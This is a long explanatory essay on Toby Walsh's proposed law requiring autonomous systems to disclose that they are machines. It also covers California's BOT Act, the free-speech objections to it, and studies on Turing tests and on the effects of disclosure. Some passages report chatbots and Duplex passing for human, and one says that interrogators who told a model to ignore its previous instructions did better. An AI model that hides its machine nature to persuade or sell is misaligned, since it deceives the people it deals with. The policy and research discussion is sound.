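# Toby Walsh's Turing Red Flag law: requiring autonomous systems to disclose that they are machines

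## The proposal of 2015–2016 and the 1865 law it is named after

The Turing Red Flag law is a proposed law that would require autonomous systems, from self-driving cars to chatbots, to make clear that they are machines. Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at UNSW Sydney, posted the proposal online in October 2015, and *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, published it in July 2016. Its design clause would require developers to build autonomous systems that people are unlikely to mistake for anything else. Its identification clause would require a system to identify itself as autonomous at the start of any interaction. Laws with a similar aim followed, though the similarity alone does not show that Walsh influenced them. California's BOT Act of 2018 covers some uses of bots (programs that act or converse online through an account or chat window), and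 Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since August 2026.

The first half of the name honours Alan Turing, the British mathematician who proposed the Turing test in 1950. In the test, as *The Meta-Turing Test* (Walsh, 2017) describes it, human judges hold typed conversations with players and decide which are people and which are machines pretending to be people. A machine does well by concealing that it is a machine, which Walsh's law would forbid. "Red Flag" comes from a British Act of 1865 that required a person with a red flag in front of steam-driven vehicles on the road.

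### What the two clauses would require

Walsh's full proposal in *Turing's Red Flag* (2015) is one sentence long. The design of an autonomous system should make it "unlikely to be mistaken for anything besides an autonomous system", and the system should say what it is whenever it begins to interact with another agent.

Walsh calls this a summary of the law's intent and leaves the wording to legal experts and technologists, who would first have to define "autonomous system". For now, he counts any system with some freedom to act independently as autonomous. A self-driving car qualifies because it works out its own route, even though it does not choose the destination. He expected negotiators to put off the exact definitions until the last moment to keep room for bargaining. The definitions matter because a lift controller that decides which car to send to which floor also has some freedom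 to act, and the identification clause as worded has no exception for machines that nobody could mistake for a person.

The design clause applies to any system that people are likely to mistake for something else, whatever its developer intended. Walsh objects to computers fooling people "intentionally or unintentionally", so a company could break such a law without meaning to deceive anyone. The wording also covers more than machines that pass for human. Walsh mentions Paro, a robot seal that therapists have tried with dementia patients, and a patient who takes Paro for a live animal has made a mistake that the clause covers. Walsh explains the clause more narrowly, saying that a system should not act in a way that leads people to think there is a human in the loop. Neither version specifies whose mistakes count, an average adult's or those of a small child or a patient with dementia.

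The identification clause requires a system to announce early on that it is a machine, before the other party thinks to ask. Walsh notes that he intended this to apply even when the other party is also a machine. His example is a bot that you send to negotiate the purchase of a car. You want your bot to be able to distinguish a human dealer from the dealer's bot, and you would not want the dealer's bot to be free to pose as a person just because you had sent software. The rule therefore protects the human buyer even though the buyer is absent from the conversation.

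A system can satisfy one clause and fail the other. A telephone assistant that has a flawless human voice but opens every call by announcing that it is a machine meets the identification clause and arguably fails the design clause. A robot vacuum cleaner that starts work without announcing that it is a machine meets the design clause but fails the identification clause.

### Cars, assistants, poker and text

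Walsh picked four areas where the law would "have bite", and gave self-driving cars the most space. Nevada had passed the first legislation permitting them in 2011, and Walsh thought it an oversight that the Act did not require the cars to identify themselves. He argued that other drivers would behave differently if they knew a car was autonomous. They could count on it to stop when the lights change and not to pull out aggressively at a four-way intersection. They would not need to leave a larger gap behind it in fog, because its radar can detect the road ahead. They might also expect it to slow down at a diversion while it works out where the road goes. He suggested distinctive plates, like those for learner drivers, or a magenta light that flashes whenever the car is driving itself. The cars should also broadcast their location, velocity and autonomy to nearby vehicles, with safeguards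 for their occupants' privacy. He supported his case with a Reuters report of a near miss in June 2015 between a Google car and a Delphi car. Both cars were autonomous, so the incident is better evidence for broadcasting a car's intentions than for labelling it as a machine.

He soon took the idea beyond computer scientists, first in an article for general readers in November 2015 and then before a parliamentary committee on road safety in New South Wales. Walsh (2016), in *Driverless Vehicles and Road Safety in NSW*, asked for at least an "A" plate, and possibly a flashing light and mandatory broadcasts as well. Most of the examples in his earlier paper concerned things that an autonomous car does reliably, but now he listed things it did badly. Google's cars followed the letter of the law so precisely, and stopped so quickly, that human drivers ran into them from behind. Autonomous cars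 struggled with the eye contact that settles who goes first at an intersection, could not reliably follow a construction worker's hand signals, and did not recognise the signs on trucks that make wide turns. This second list gets shorter as the cars improve, but Walsh also argued that once computers drive better than people, other road users will want to know which cars have a human at the wheel.

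Walsh had some support from the industry. His submission quotes Andrew Ng and Yuanqing Lin of the Chinese technology company Baidu, who argued in *Wired* that self-driving cars should look distinctive and had painted their own white on top and red below. The committee questioned Walsh in June 2016. According to the transcript, NSW Parliament's *Driverless Vehicles and Road Safety in New South Wales* (2016), the chair asked whether signboards along the trial roads, which Singapore required, would meet his concern. Walsh thought them useful but insufficient, because someone who comes across the car may not have seen the publicity. Chris Siorokos of the motoring organisation NRMA was less concerned, and told the same hearing that autonomous cars could mix with ordinary traffic without great difficulty. He worried more about drivers who switch between automated and conventional cars and forget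 which one they are in.

Walsh also considered virtual assistants. When he asked Apple's Siri whether it was a computer, it replied, "I can neither confirm nor deny my current existential status." When he asked whether it was human, it said that it was an assistant and that nothing else mattered. It called the question of whether it was an AI rather personal. He judged that Siri came close to violating the law because it started conversations without identifying itself and its answers might deceive. He admitted that few people, if any, believed Siri was human, and that a couple of questions would expose it. But he worried about the precedent and about people who are easier to fool. His five-year-old daughter had a doll that answered questions through a Bluetooth link to Siri, and he was not sure she understood that the answers came from a smartphone rather than the doll.

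Bots in online poker draw complaints of unfairness because they never tire, compute odds accurately and remember how everyone has played. Most poker sites already banned them, and Walsh suspected that most human players would want to know if an opponent was a machine. He said that bots were still poor at reading their opponents' psychology, but a Carnegie Mellon program beat top professionals in January 2017, as the lawyer Jacob Turner notes when discussing the proposal in the book *Robot Rules*.

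Walsh concedes that computer-generated text is a grey area. The Associated Press was already using a program to write most of its reports on US corporate earnings. Such programs were typically neither autonomous nor interactive, so a narrow reading of the law would exclude them. Walsh replies that they do interact with the world over a longer time, and that readers may well mistake their output for human writing. He would prefer to know when a computer wrote a text. Readers may not care whether a program compiled a table of stock prices, but they may care whether one produced a match report, a football commentary in a synthetic copy of Lionel Messi's voice, or piano music in the style of Chopin. Walsh says a line should be drawn somewhere but does not specify where.

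### Reasons, costs and the charge that it is too early

Walsh gives his reasons mostly as questions about what could go wrong. An AI might impersonate someone we trust and trick us into doing what it wants. Accidents might happen because people credit a system with human-level ability that it lacks. We might also grow attached to a system or fall in love with it. He draws on three films (*Blade Runner*, *Ex Machina* and *Metropolis*) and a handful of anecdotes. In one, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked for privacy so that she could talk to ELIZA, a program he described in 1966 as a parody of a psychotherapist.

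The ELIZA story supports the law less well than it seems to. As Weizenbaum later told it, the secretary had watched him work on the program for months and surely knew it was only a program, but she still wanted to be alone with it. Walsh also tells of students who played with Aibo, a robot dog, and quickly began to ascribe emotions to it, though they can hardly have thought it was a real dog. In both cases people grew attached to a machine, or overestimated its inner life, while knowing it was a machine, so an announcement at the start would have told them nothing new. The argument from impersonation is much stronger, because there the harm depends on the victim not knowing.

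Walsh concedes that the law has some drawbacks. Systems that pretend to be human might make interactive fiction more engaging and, more controversially, robots that do so might be better caregivers and companions for the elderly. The law would also get in the way of Turing tests, though he expected researchers to move on to tests of explicit skills. He answers these points only by saying that there are many more reasons on the other side. He offers a useful precedent for the design clause, a 2004 California law that bars people from displaying toy guns in public unless the toys are clear or brightly coloured, so that police officers do not mistake them for real ones. Like the design clause, that law regulates appearance, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

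Walsh says there are several arguments against the proposal, but he discusses only the objection that it is far too early to worry and that raising the problem feeds the hype about AI going wrong. He gives four replies.

- Autonomous vehicles were only a few years away. Nevada had already legislated, and a German committee was drafting rules of its own.
- Computers had already fooled many people. Walsh had once guessed that a self-service checkout recognised fruit by its colour and shape, until a friend pointed to the CCTV display behind him, where a human operator was doing the classifying.
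- People are quick to overrate what computers can do, as the students did with Aibo.
- A new technology is at its most dangerous when people first adopt it and society has not yet adjusted.

The checkout story supports Walsh's law only indirectly, because he mistook a human for a machine and the law puts no duty on humans. If every machine identified itself, a checkout that didn't would have to have a person behind it. None of the four replies deals with hype. The last reply is the most substantial, and with it Walsh concedes that society may repeal the law once AI systems become the norm, as it did with the red flag law for motor cars.

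### The Locomotive Acts and the analogy

Parliament wrote the Locomotives Act of 1865 for steam traction engines, most of them agricultural. The Act required a crew of at least three. One of them had to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag, warn riders and drivers of horses, signal the engine to stop when necessary, and help the horses past. The Act also cut the speed limits set in 1861, from ten miles an hour to four on the open road and from five to two in towns. In 1878 Parliament dropped the flag and let the walker come as close as twenty yards, but kept the speed limits. Some local authorities exceeded their powers by continuing to require the flag through byelaws. An Act of 1896 created a class of light locomotives, under three tons, and freed them from the three-person crew, the walker and the old speed limits. Their new limit was fourteen miles an hour, which local authorities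 could lower.

Walsh's brief account of this history needs some correction. He says the law applied to "any motorized vehicle" and ended in 1896, but the national flag requirement ended in 1878. He notes that the first British motoring fatality, the pedestrian Bridget Driscoll, died in the same year that the speed limit rose. She died in August 1896, before the new limit took effect on 14 November. He also cites the rate of serious injuries in Britain in 1926, which was one for every thirteen vehicles, but this followed three decades of mass motoring and isn't evidence about the effect of flags. He repeats the common view that the railways profited from the Act, though whether railway interests pushed for the restrictions is disputed.

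None of this damages the proposal much, but naming it after the Red Flag Act might. Opponents of regulation often cite the Act as a law that stifled a new industry, and Walsh grants that it restricted vehicles more than safety required, which he calls "a bad thing." He wants to keep only the sentiment, which he describes as the public's right to a warning until society has adjusted.

Keeping only the warning from the 1865 law would remove the speed limits and the extra crew, which did most of the harm. The warning would also need a new form, because an engine cannot go faster than the person carrying a flag in front of it. A plate, a light or a sentence at the start of a phone call would not slow anything down. According to the NSW Parliament transcript of the New South Wales hearing, committee member Nick Lalich wanted companies left free to develop the technology as they wished, but made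 an exception for rules on where trials take place and how test vehicles are marked. The charge of overregulation therefore has little force against the identification clause. It has more force against the design clause, which would keep whole products off the market, including the convincing robot companions that Walsh concedes might do some good.

The two warnings also differ in purpose. People in 1865 could already tell a traction engine from a horse, and the flag warned them that an engine was coming so they had time to get a nervous animal under control. Walsh's law would tell people that they are dealing with a machine, which helps only if knowing this changes what they do next. A poker player who learns that an opponent is a machine can leave the table, but it is less clear what someone who asks Siri for the weather would do differently. The steam carriages of the 1830s are a small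 counterexample to the law's design clause. As a courtesy to other road users, their builders made them look less like machines by hiding the chimney and moving parts from the front, and they also muffled the steam.

The history supports Walsh's warning about definitions. In 1895 police in Farnham stopped a light petrol car belonging to John Henry Knight. Magistrates fined Knight and his assistant for using a locomotive without a licence, under rules Parliament had written for engines weighing many tons. A law that covers any system with "some sort of freedom to act independently" could likewise apply to later inventions it was not written for.

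The reason for a disclosure duty also affects whether it should later be repealed. A duty based on the unfamiliarity of machines becomes unnecessary as people get used to them. At the first British motor exhibition, in 1895, the horses on the road reportedly took no notice of the cars. Walsh told the committee that roads might carry only autonomous vehicles in 30 or 40 years, and the case for an "A" plate would then lapse. But a bot that impersonates a relative to extract money does just as much harm once bots are common, and a repeal modelled on that of 1896 would remove the protection when people met such bots most often.

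Walsh mentions in passing some everyday labels that make better precedents than the flag does: learner plates, coloured toy guns, and the notice that many countries require before anyone records a phone call. He ends the paper with the phone notice, imagining a future call that opens with "You are about to interact with an AI bot" and lets the caller press 1 for a real person. Neither clause of his law would require the option to speak to a person.

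### An earlier principle, and what Walsh has said since

The central idea dates back at least to 2010, when a group of British researchers convened by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) drew up five Principles of Robotics. The fourth is that robots are manufactured artefacts, that designers should not make them deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and that their machine nature should be transparent. This is close to the design clause, but Walsh's paper does not cite it. The British principle is milder in that it ties deception to the exploitation of vulnerable people, while Walsh's wording would also cover harmless deception. It also has no counterpart to the identification clause, and it was guidance for people who design and use robots, whereas Walsh wanted legislation.

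Walsh repeated the proposal in his 2017 book *Android Dreams*, again cautioning that he was summarising an intent and that a real law would need to define an autonomous system precisely. Turner cites that version and puts a "law of identification" first in a list of possible basic laws for robots.

Walsh reconsidered part of the proposal in his paper on the meta-Turing test, which he wrote around 2017 and posted online in 2022. In this variant of Turing's game, humans and machines all judge one another. A machine passes if people consistently take it for human and it can reliably pick out the machines that people recognise as machines. Walsh designed the test to defeat simple tricks like those of a chatbot that in 2014 persuaded a third of its judges that it was a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Because a machine still has to pass for human, he accepts that the law might need an exemption so that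 researchers can test machine intelligence. In 2015 he had expected tests based on deception to die out. He also narrows the design clause to a rule against machines that people could mistake for humans, which would not cover the robot seal.

In February 2026 Walsh told the National Press Club of Australia that the country needed new AI laws. UNSW's *‘Dangerously unprepared’* (2026) reports that he was angry about deepfakes and about AI companions that undermine people's ability to connect with each other. He was also worried about attachment and impersonation in 2015, but the university's account of the speech does not mention the Turing Red Flag law or any duty on machines to identify themselves.

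## 2017–2019: California's bot law and the free speech objection

Walsh argued mostly from films and anecdotes, but the US presidential election of 2016 soon provided better examples. *Bots* (2018), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill that became the BOT Act, cites an Oxford study of about 19.4 million Twitter posts. The study found that automated support for Donald Trump exceeded automated support for Hillary Clinton by five to one in the days before the election. The researchers treated an account as highly automated if it posted at least 450 times on election topics during data collection. Such accounts produced close to 18 per cent of the Twitter traffic about the election. A count of posts cannot distinguish a program from a very active person, and California's legislators soon faced the same difficulty.

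In September 2017 Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called in the *New York Times* for a rule that an AI must disclose that it is not human. The rule is close to Walsh's identification clause. *Regulating Bot Speech* (Lamo and Calo, 2019) cites Etzioni's article among the calls that legislators were beginning to heed.

In May 2018, Google played two recordings of Duplex, a system that phones businesses on its user's behalf, booking a haircut and calling a restaurant. Duplex spoke with human "ums" and pauses and did not say it was a machine. After an outcry, Google said that these were only demonstrations and that it was designing Duplex "with disclosure built-in", as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, reported at the time. Such disclosure would satisfy Walsh's identification clause, though arguably not the design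 clause.

### The Act, element by element

State senator Robert Hertzberg introduced the California bill in February 2018, Governor Jerry Brown signed it on 28 September, and it took effect on 1 July 2019. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Siri* (2018) calls it the first of its kind in the United States. The main provision of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) is one long sentence, and almost every phrase in it makes the law narrower than the one Walsh proposed.

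The Act binds anyone who uses a bot, including companies, associations and government agencies, but puts no duty on programmers who write bots for others to use. It therefore has no counterpart to Walsh's design clause. The Act does not limit how convincingly a company can make a bot imitate a person, and liability depends on how someone later uses it.

The Act defines a bot as an online account that runs automatically, with a person producing none or almost none of its posts and other actions, and it defines "online" as on a public-facing website or application. This leaves out cars and robots, and apparently Duplex, which makes phone calls. It may also leave out some chat windows. In *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure*, an article for business trial lawyers, Schwartz (2019) gives the example of a customer service account that asks the first few questions automatically before an employee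 takes over.

The enacted ban applies to any public-facing site, but Schwartz also writes that it reaches only bots on social media platforms with at least 10 million users, and EFF described it as a law for large platforms. The Act defines an "online platform" as a site or application with at least 10 million monthly US visitors, but uses the term only to say that it imposes no duty on the companies that provide services to such platforms. Earlier drafts defined a bot as an account "on an online platform", which may explain the confusion.

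The user must also intend to mislead someone about the bot's artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication. Someone who lets a bot pass for human might therefore escape liability if everything it writes is true. Walsh's clauses do not require intent.

Even deliberate deception violates the Act only if it is meant to encourage a purchase or sale of goods or services, or to influence a vote in an election. In Schwartz's example, the operator of an account that posts automated alerts about the California Highway Patrol could, without violating the Act, pretend that a person writes them. This limit also weakens the Act against impersonation of someone the victim trusts, the harm for which Walsh's case is strongest. A bot that poses as a relative and begs for money isn't obviously selling anything, though the scheme may well be fraud. The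 Act also covers only communication with a "person", whereas Walsh wanted his rule to apply between two machines as well.

A user who discloses the bot is not liable, provided that the notice is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot deals with. The Act does not say when the notice must appear, whereas Walsh wanted it at the start of any interaction. Schwartz thinks that the word "bot" in an account's name or biography would probably be enough.

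The Act names no enforcer and sets no penalty. The most likely route to enforcement is California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers any unlawful business practice. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, the Attorney General, various local prosecutors, and people who have lost money or property through the practice can sue under that law. Schwartz doubts that a court would let private individuals sue under the BOT Act itself, because he found nothing in the legislative history suggesting that legislators intended this. A deceived customer could still sue for fraud, or use a breach of the Act to support an unfair competition claim. Voters have less recourse, because it's hard to prove how a bot's influence on an election harmed any one of them.

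### The first draft and EFF's objections

Hertzberg's bill began much closer to Walsh's proposal. The March 2018 version defined a bot as any machine or program designed to behave like a person so that a reasonable person could not tell it was artificial. It covered online communication on any subject and required bots that spoke to say aloud at the beginning that they were bots. Platforms with at least 50 million monthly US visitors would have had to let users report suspected bots, then investigate, normally within 72 hours, and decide whether to label or remove them.

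The resemblance does not show that Walsh influenced the bill. The committee's analysis relies on press reports and on studies of Twitter, and names an advocacy group, Common Sense Kids Action, as the bill's source. Neither that analysis nor the enacted text mentions Walsh.

The first draft applied only to people who intended to mislead, so the committee considered it fairly narrow. But in April Hertzberg agreed to an amendment that would presume this intent unless the user disclosed the bot. Failing to disclose a bot would then be enough to break the law, so EFF had good reason to call the bill an across-the-board labelling mandate.

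In its letter of 21 May 2018, EFF (2018) made three main objections. The first was that the bill compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. EFF argued that bots often carry their programmers' speech, and that a forced label can spoil what the programmers are trying to do. It mentioned a Twitter bot that posts poetry without identifying itself, and another that makes fun of people who cannot resist arguing, even with a bot.

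EFF also warned that officials could hardly enforce the rule without unmasking anonymous speakers. Its last concern was the reporting system. Platforms guess whether an account is automated from signs such as keystroke timing and mouse movements, so they can mistake people who use privacy tools or dictate their text for bots. Some accounts are run by a person and software together, so neither "human" nor "bot" describes them. Malicious users could report opponents as bots to silence them, much as anti-vaccination activists had abused Facebook's reporting tools against their critics.

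EFF's deeper disagreement with Walsh is about whether mistaking a machine for a person is a harm in itself. Walsh assumed that people have a right to a warning. EFF sympathised with the wish to know, but held that the mistake alone does not justify a legal mandate. It asked legislators to explain, for each setting, why it matters that a bot is speaking. It could see why it matters in an election, because a few people with many bots can fake a consensus.

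The California Legislature amended the bill five times between March and August 2018. It limited the ban to sales and votes, dropped the platforms' duty to investigate reports, and replaced the definition of a bot. An intermediate definition had covered any account "designed to mimic" a person's, which would have included a parody account run entirely by hand. EFF called the result "a crucial victory".

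### Whether a disclosure law can survive in court

Lamo and Calo's analysis helps explain why the narrower law was safer. They accept that the First Amendment probably covers automated speech, and ask how a court would treat a law that made every social bot identify itself. Such a law compels speech because the person behind the bot must state a fact they might prefer to leave out. Courts accept compelled disclosure most readily in commerce, where it need only be reasonably related to preventing deception of consumers. Courts have also upheld rules that make political advertisers identify themselves.

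Neither justification applies to bots used as art. Lamo and Calo discuss @MagicRealismBot, which posts magical realist storylines and may or may not be automated, and suggest that the uncertainty is part of the work. A law for all bots would need a separate justification for each use, and legislators would have to add more as new uses appeared. This makes it hard to apply Walsh's identification clause to speech in the United States, a serious problem because he meant the clause to cover any interaction. The objection is much weaker against requiring a plate or a flashing light on a car.

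Narrowing the law to sales and votes makes it harder to defend in one respect. Courts usually uphold reasonable rules about the manner of speech, such as limits on the volume of a concert, but only if the rules apply regardless of subject matter. A law about sales and votes depends on subject matter, so California would have to defend it under the stricter approach to compelled speech. Lamo and Calo still think narrowing the law is wiser.

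Lamo and Calo are less sure that labels would do much good. Bots cause many of their political harms through numbers, by inflating a politician's following, making a topic trend or flooding a hashtag with nonsense, and labelled bots can still do all of this. A platform could discount or block labelled accounts, but that worries them too, because a foreign government could use the labels to block every bot that criticises it.

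Lamo and Calo describe unmasking more precisely than EFF does. They imagine a Twitter account that keeps criticising a local politician, who reports it to a prosecutor as an undisclosed bot. If a person runs the account, the prosecutor can't confirm that without learning who the person is. The Supreme Court has protected anonymous political speech since 1960, yet neither the Act nor any proposal that Lamo and Calo had seen gave accused humans a way to clear themselves anonymously. They suggest that a platform or trusted third party could certify that someone is human without revealing a name. In 2019 they thought most people could still prove they were human by holding a conversation, but that this would get harder as bots improved. *Bots* (2025), an analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites a study of 1,000 people in which most failed to tell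 a bot's social media posts from a human's.

The lawyer John Frank Weaver replied to EFF after legislators had narrowed the bill to sales and votes, but before they had settled its final wording. In *Everything Is Not Terminator*, Weaver (2018) goes further than most in believing that the First Amendment protects the speech of AI itself, but he does not think this makes every bot law unconstitutional. He expected courts to apply "exacting scrutiny" to rules on political speech, which requires a narrowly tailored law and an overriding state interest. He thought the bill met both conditions because the 2016 election had shown the need to stop foreign governments from swaying votes with bots, and a label does not cap campaigning or prevent anyone from speaking. The Supreme Court had upheld disclosure rules for election advertising on similar grounds.

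Weaver thinks the worry about anonymity is irrelevant to political and commercial bots, because a programmer can post the same message by hand from an anonymous account. This addresses the objection that the law silences anonymous programmers, but not Lamo and Calo's example of a person who has always posted by hand and still faces an investigation.

*I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the *Houston Law Review* written after the Act took effect, also concludes that the law would probably survive a challenge. No US court had yet ruled on bots' speech when the comment appeared, so these conclusions are all predictions.

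### Too weak, and seldom tested

Other critics complained that the bill did too little. Consumers Union (2018), the advocacy division of Consumer Reports, opposed it in a letter of 30 August and asked legislators to try again the following year. It argued that people run most fraudulent accounts, with some help from software. If one person managed 100 accounts as a full-time job and wrote most of the posts, the bill's definition of a bot would cover none of those accounts. Consumers Union wanted a law against artificial amplification, whether or not a machine was responsible.

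EFF praised the same definition because it doesn't cover scheduled tweets and holiday auto-replies. Both are right about its effect. A definition broad enough to cover the fake accounts could also cover ordinary people who use the same tools, and Consumers Union admitted it was unclear how to tell the two apart.

Consumers Union also complained that the bill had no explicit enforcement mechanism and put no pressure on platforms, which earn money from engagement even when fake accounts produce it. Weaver thought dropping the platforms' duty was a mistake, since they are best placed to remove bots. He would have given them more than 72 hours and let them suspend accounts, so that people suspended by mistake could appeal. But an appeal could itself force people to prove who they are, which was one of EFF's objections to the duty. In a BuzzFeed News article, Calo and Lamo also suggested that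 government might do better to hold platforms accountable than to require every bot to disclose itself.

Legislators expected little enforcement. Schwartz quotes an official estimate that investigating and prosecuting violations would cost the state tens of thousands of dollars, which he takes to mean less than one full-time lawyer a year. There appears to have been no well-publicised prosecution, private lawsuit or ruling under the Act by December 2026, although a quiet settlement would be hard to find. By contrast, California's newer law on companion chatbots expressly allows private lawsuits (*When AI Feels Human*, The National Law Review, 2026).

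In 2025 Assembly Member Lori Wilson tried to replace the BOT Act's ban with a rule much closer to Walsh's identification clause. The amended bill would have required anyone using a bot that a reasonable person could take for human to ensure that it disclosed that it was a bot when it first communicated and answered truthfully if asked. It would also have removed the limit to sales and votes and the need to prove intent, and expressly allowed state and local prosecutors to seek civil penalties.

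EFF objected again that a general duty to disclose would violate the First Amendment. The Assembly committee called this debatable. It argued that a programmer who writes a bot's replies in advance is plainly speaking through it, but that a generative AI system has a weaker link to a human speaker because nobody chooses its particular words. It also noted that courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements. The committee conceded that some bots follow one person's message so closely that the rule might still infringe that person's rights.

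The argument never reached a court. A committee held back the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) on 29 August 2025, and the 2026 text of California's *Business and Professions Code § 17941* (2018) shows no changes since the section was enacted.

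## 2019–2026: experiments on what disclosure does

Walsh's proposal depends on two factual assumptions: that people will mistake machines for humans, and that telling them they are dealing with a machine will do some good. Experiments since 2019 support the first assumption much better than the second.

### Whether people can tell

Large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots, can now pass the Turing test, from which Walsh's law takes part of its name. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had interrogators exchange typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then pick the person. An interrogator who could not tell them apart would pick the machine about half the time, but interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73 per cent of its games.

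*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives a fuller account of 1,023 of these games, played by 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 paid participants recruited online. Five minutes might be too short to expose a machine, so Jones and Bergen also ran 396 fifteen-minute games with 205 online participants, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. They included ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine. The table shows how often interrogators picked each system as the human.

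| System | Instructions | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Detailed persona | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | Detailed persona | Not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 | Detailed persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | Brief | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | Brief | 36% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | Brief | 21% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 23% | 17% |

The detailed persona was an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The brief instructions told the system to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave some background, but did not specify a persona. With the brief instructions, the undergraduates could reliably pick out both GPT-4.5 and Llama. Jones and Bergen note that a model with no instructions at all would fail simply by saying it was an AI. This is a difficulty for Walsh's design clause, because a customer can use written instructions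 to make a model pass for human even if the company that trained it did nothing to make it do so.

Interrogators who knew about language models or often used chatbots did not reliably do better. Most interrogators made small talk. Those who did best said something bizarre or tried a trick, such as telling the machine to ignore its previous instructions. Few people would try this on a stranger who phones about a delivery. Jones and Bergen could not tell whether the tricks worked or whether better interrogators happened to use them.

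The interrogators also knew that one of their two partners was a machine. People get no such warning in ordinary life, so they may be easier to fool than the results suggest. But the conversations were short and between strangers, with little at stake, so they don't show whether a machine could pass for someone's relative over several weeks.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish because there is less Finnish text to train on and everyday speech differs markedly from formal language. In May 2026 they had 36 people question another participant and ChatGPT 5.2. Seventeen judges correctly identified the machine, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The model had written its own role instructions from the description given to human players, so it needed no persona from the researchers. Judges who relied on language did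 worst, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. With so few judges, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate ability to tell the two apart.

Speech may not make AI much easier to identify. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI systems disclose that they are AI, cites a study in which listeners correctly identified AI-generated speech only 60 per cent of the time.

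### What disclosure costs

Two experiments published in 2019, the year after Google demonstrated Duplex, tested what happens when a machine that could pass for human discloses that it is a machine.

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. The customers came from a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself before the conversation, as Walsh's identification clause would require, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7 per cent. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and thought it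 less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

The loss was smaller when the chatbot disclosed later and when customers had previous experience with AI. Late disclosure helps the seller, but the customer hears some of the sales pitch before getting the warning.

The calls were highly structured, and few people in 2019 had talked with a capable AI, so the size of the fall is a poor guide to the effect of disclosure in 2026. AI callers also do not always match skilled people. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, found them substantially less effective than humans at getting borrowers to repay overdue loans. A year later, borrowers the AI had called first had repaid 1 per cent less of the initial late payment than borrowers only humans had called.

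The other 2019 experiment used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds each with a human or a bot (*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*). They told about half the participants the truth about their partner and misled the rest.

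In a repeated game, people cooperated more with a bot they believed was human than with real humans, mainly because cooperation between people declined over the rounds while the bot's algorithm kept it steady. When players knew it was a bot, cooperation fell by about ten percentage points, more than the bot's original advantage. People also cooperated less with humans they mistook for bots, so the belief alone was enough to reduce cooperation. Telling another 190 participants before they played that people do better if they treat the bot like a human did not increase cooperation.

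In the first experiment, disclosure reduced the company's sales, but the results don't show whether the customers who declined were worse off. In the game, disclosure probably reduced the players' earnings, because those who cooperated more tended to earn more.

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) studied a different kind of disclosure, in which people admit to using AI in their work. Trust in them fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and different framings did not prevent this. The pattern held across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

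Schilke and Reimann's follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), found that disclosing AI use made people's work seem less typical, less committed and less authentic. In one example, a manager admits to using ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates, and her colleagues may suspect her of avoiding her own judgement. These results do not show that a bot would lose trust for the same reasons, since nobody expects a bot to work without AI. They are more relevant to Walsh's wish to know when a computer wrote a text, because writers who expect to lose trust have a motive not to disclose AI use. However, in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less*, the researchers say their findings suggest that being exposed later erodes trust even more.

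### Whether a label protects

Disclosure changed people's behaviour on sales calls, but in a more recent test, labels on written political arguments had almost no effect on how persuasive they were. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) analysed responses from 1,601 Americans surveyed in July 2024. Each person read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label.

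On average, the messages raised support for the policy by 9.74 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The AI label changed support by 0.11 points compared with no label (95 per cent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Support rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human one, but that difference could also be chance. Nearly 95 per cent of those who saw the AI label believed it, so readers had not overlooked it. Only older people responded noticeably worse to the AI label than to the human one.

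Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people have firm views. They designed the study to detect a difference of three points, so it could have missed a smaller one. They also corrected factual errors in the messages, so the experiment does not show whether labels help people reject false arguments. A label that made readers resist accurate arguments would not obviously have protected them.

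Other studies of labels have had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI rather than a human. In another experiment, disclosure made little difference when the messages were tailored to the reader's personality. If that result holds up, labels would work least well against the bots that are best at manipulating people.

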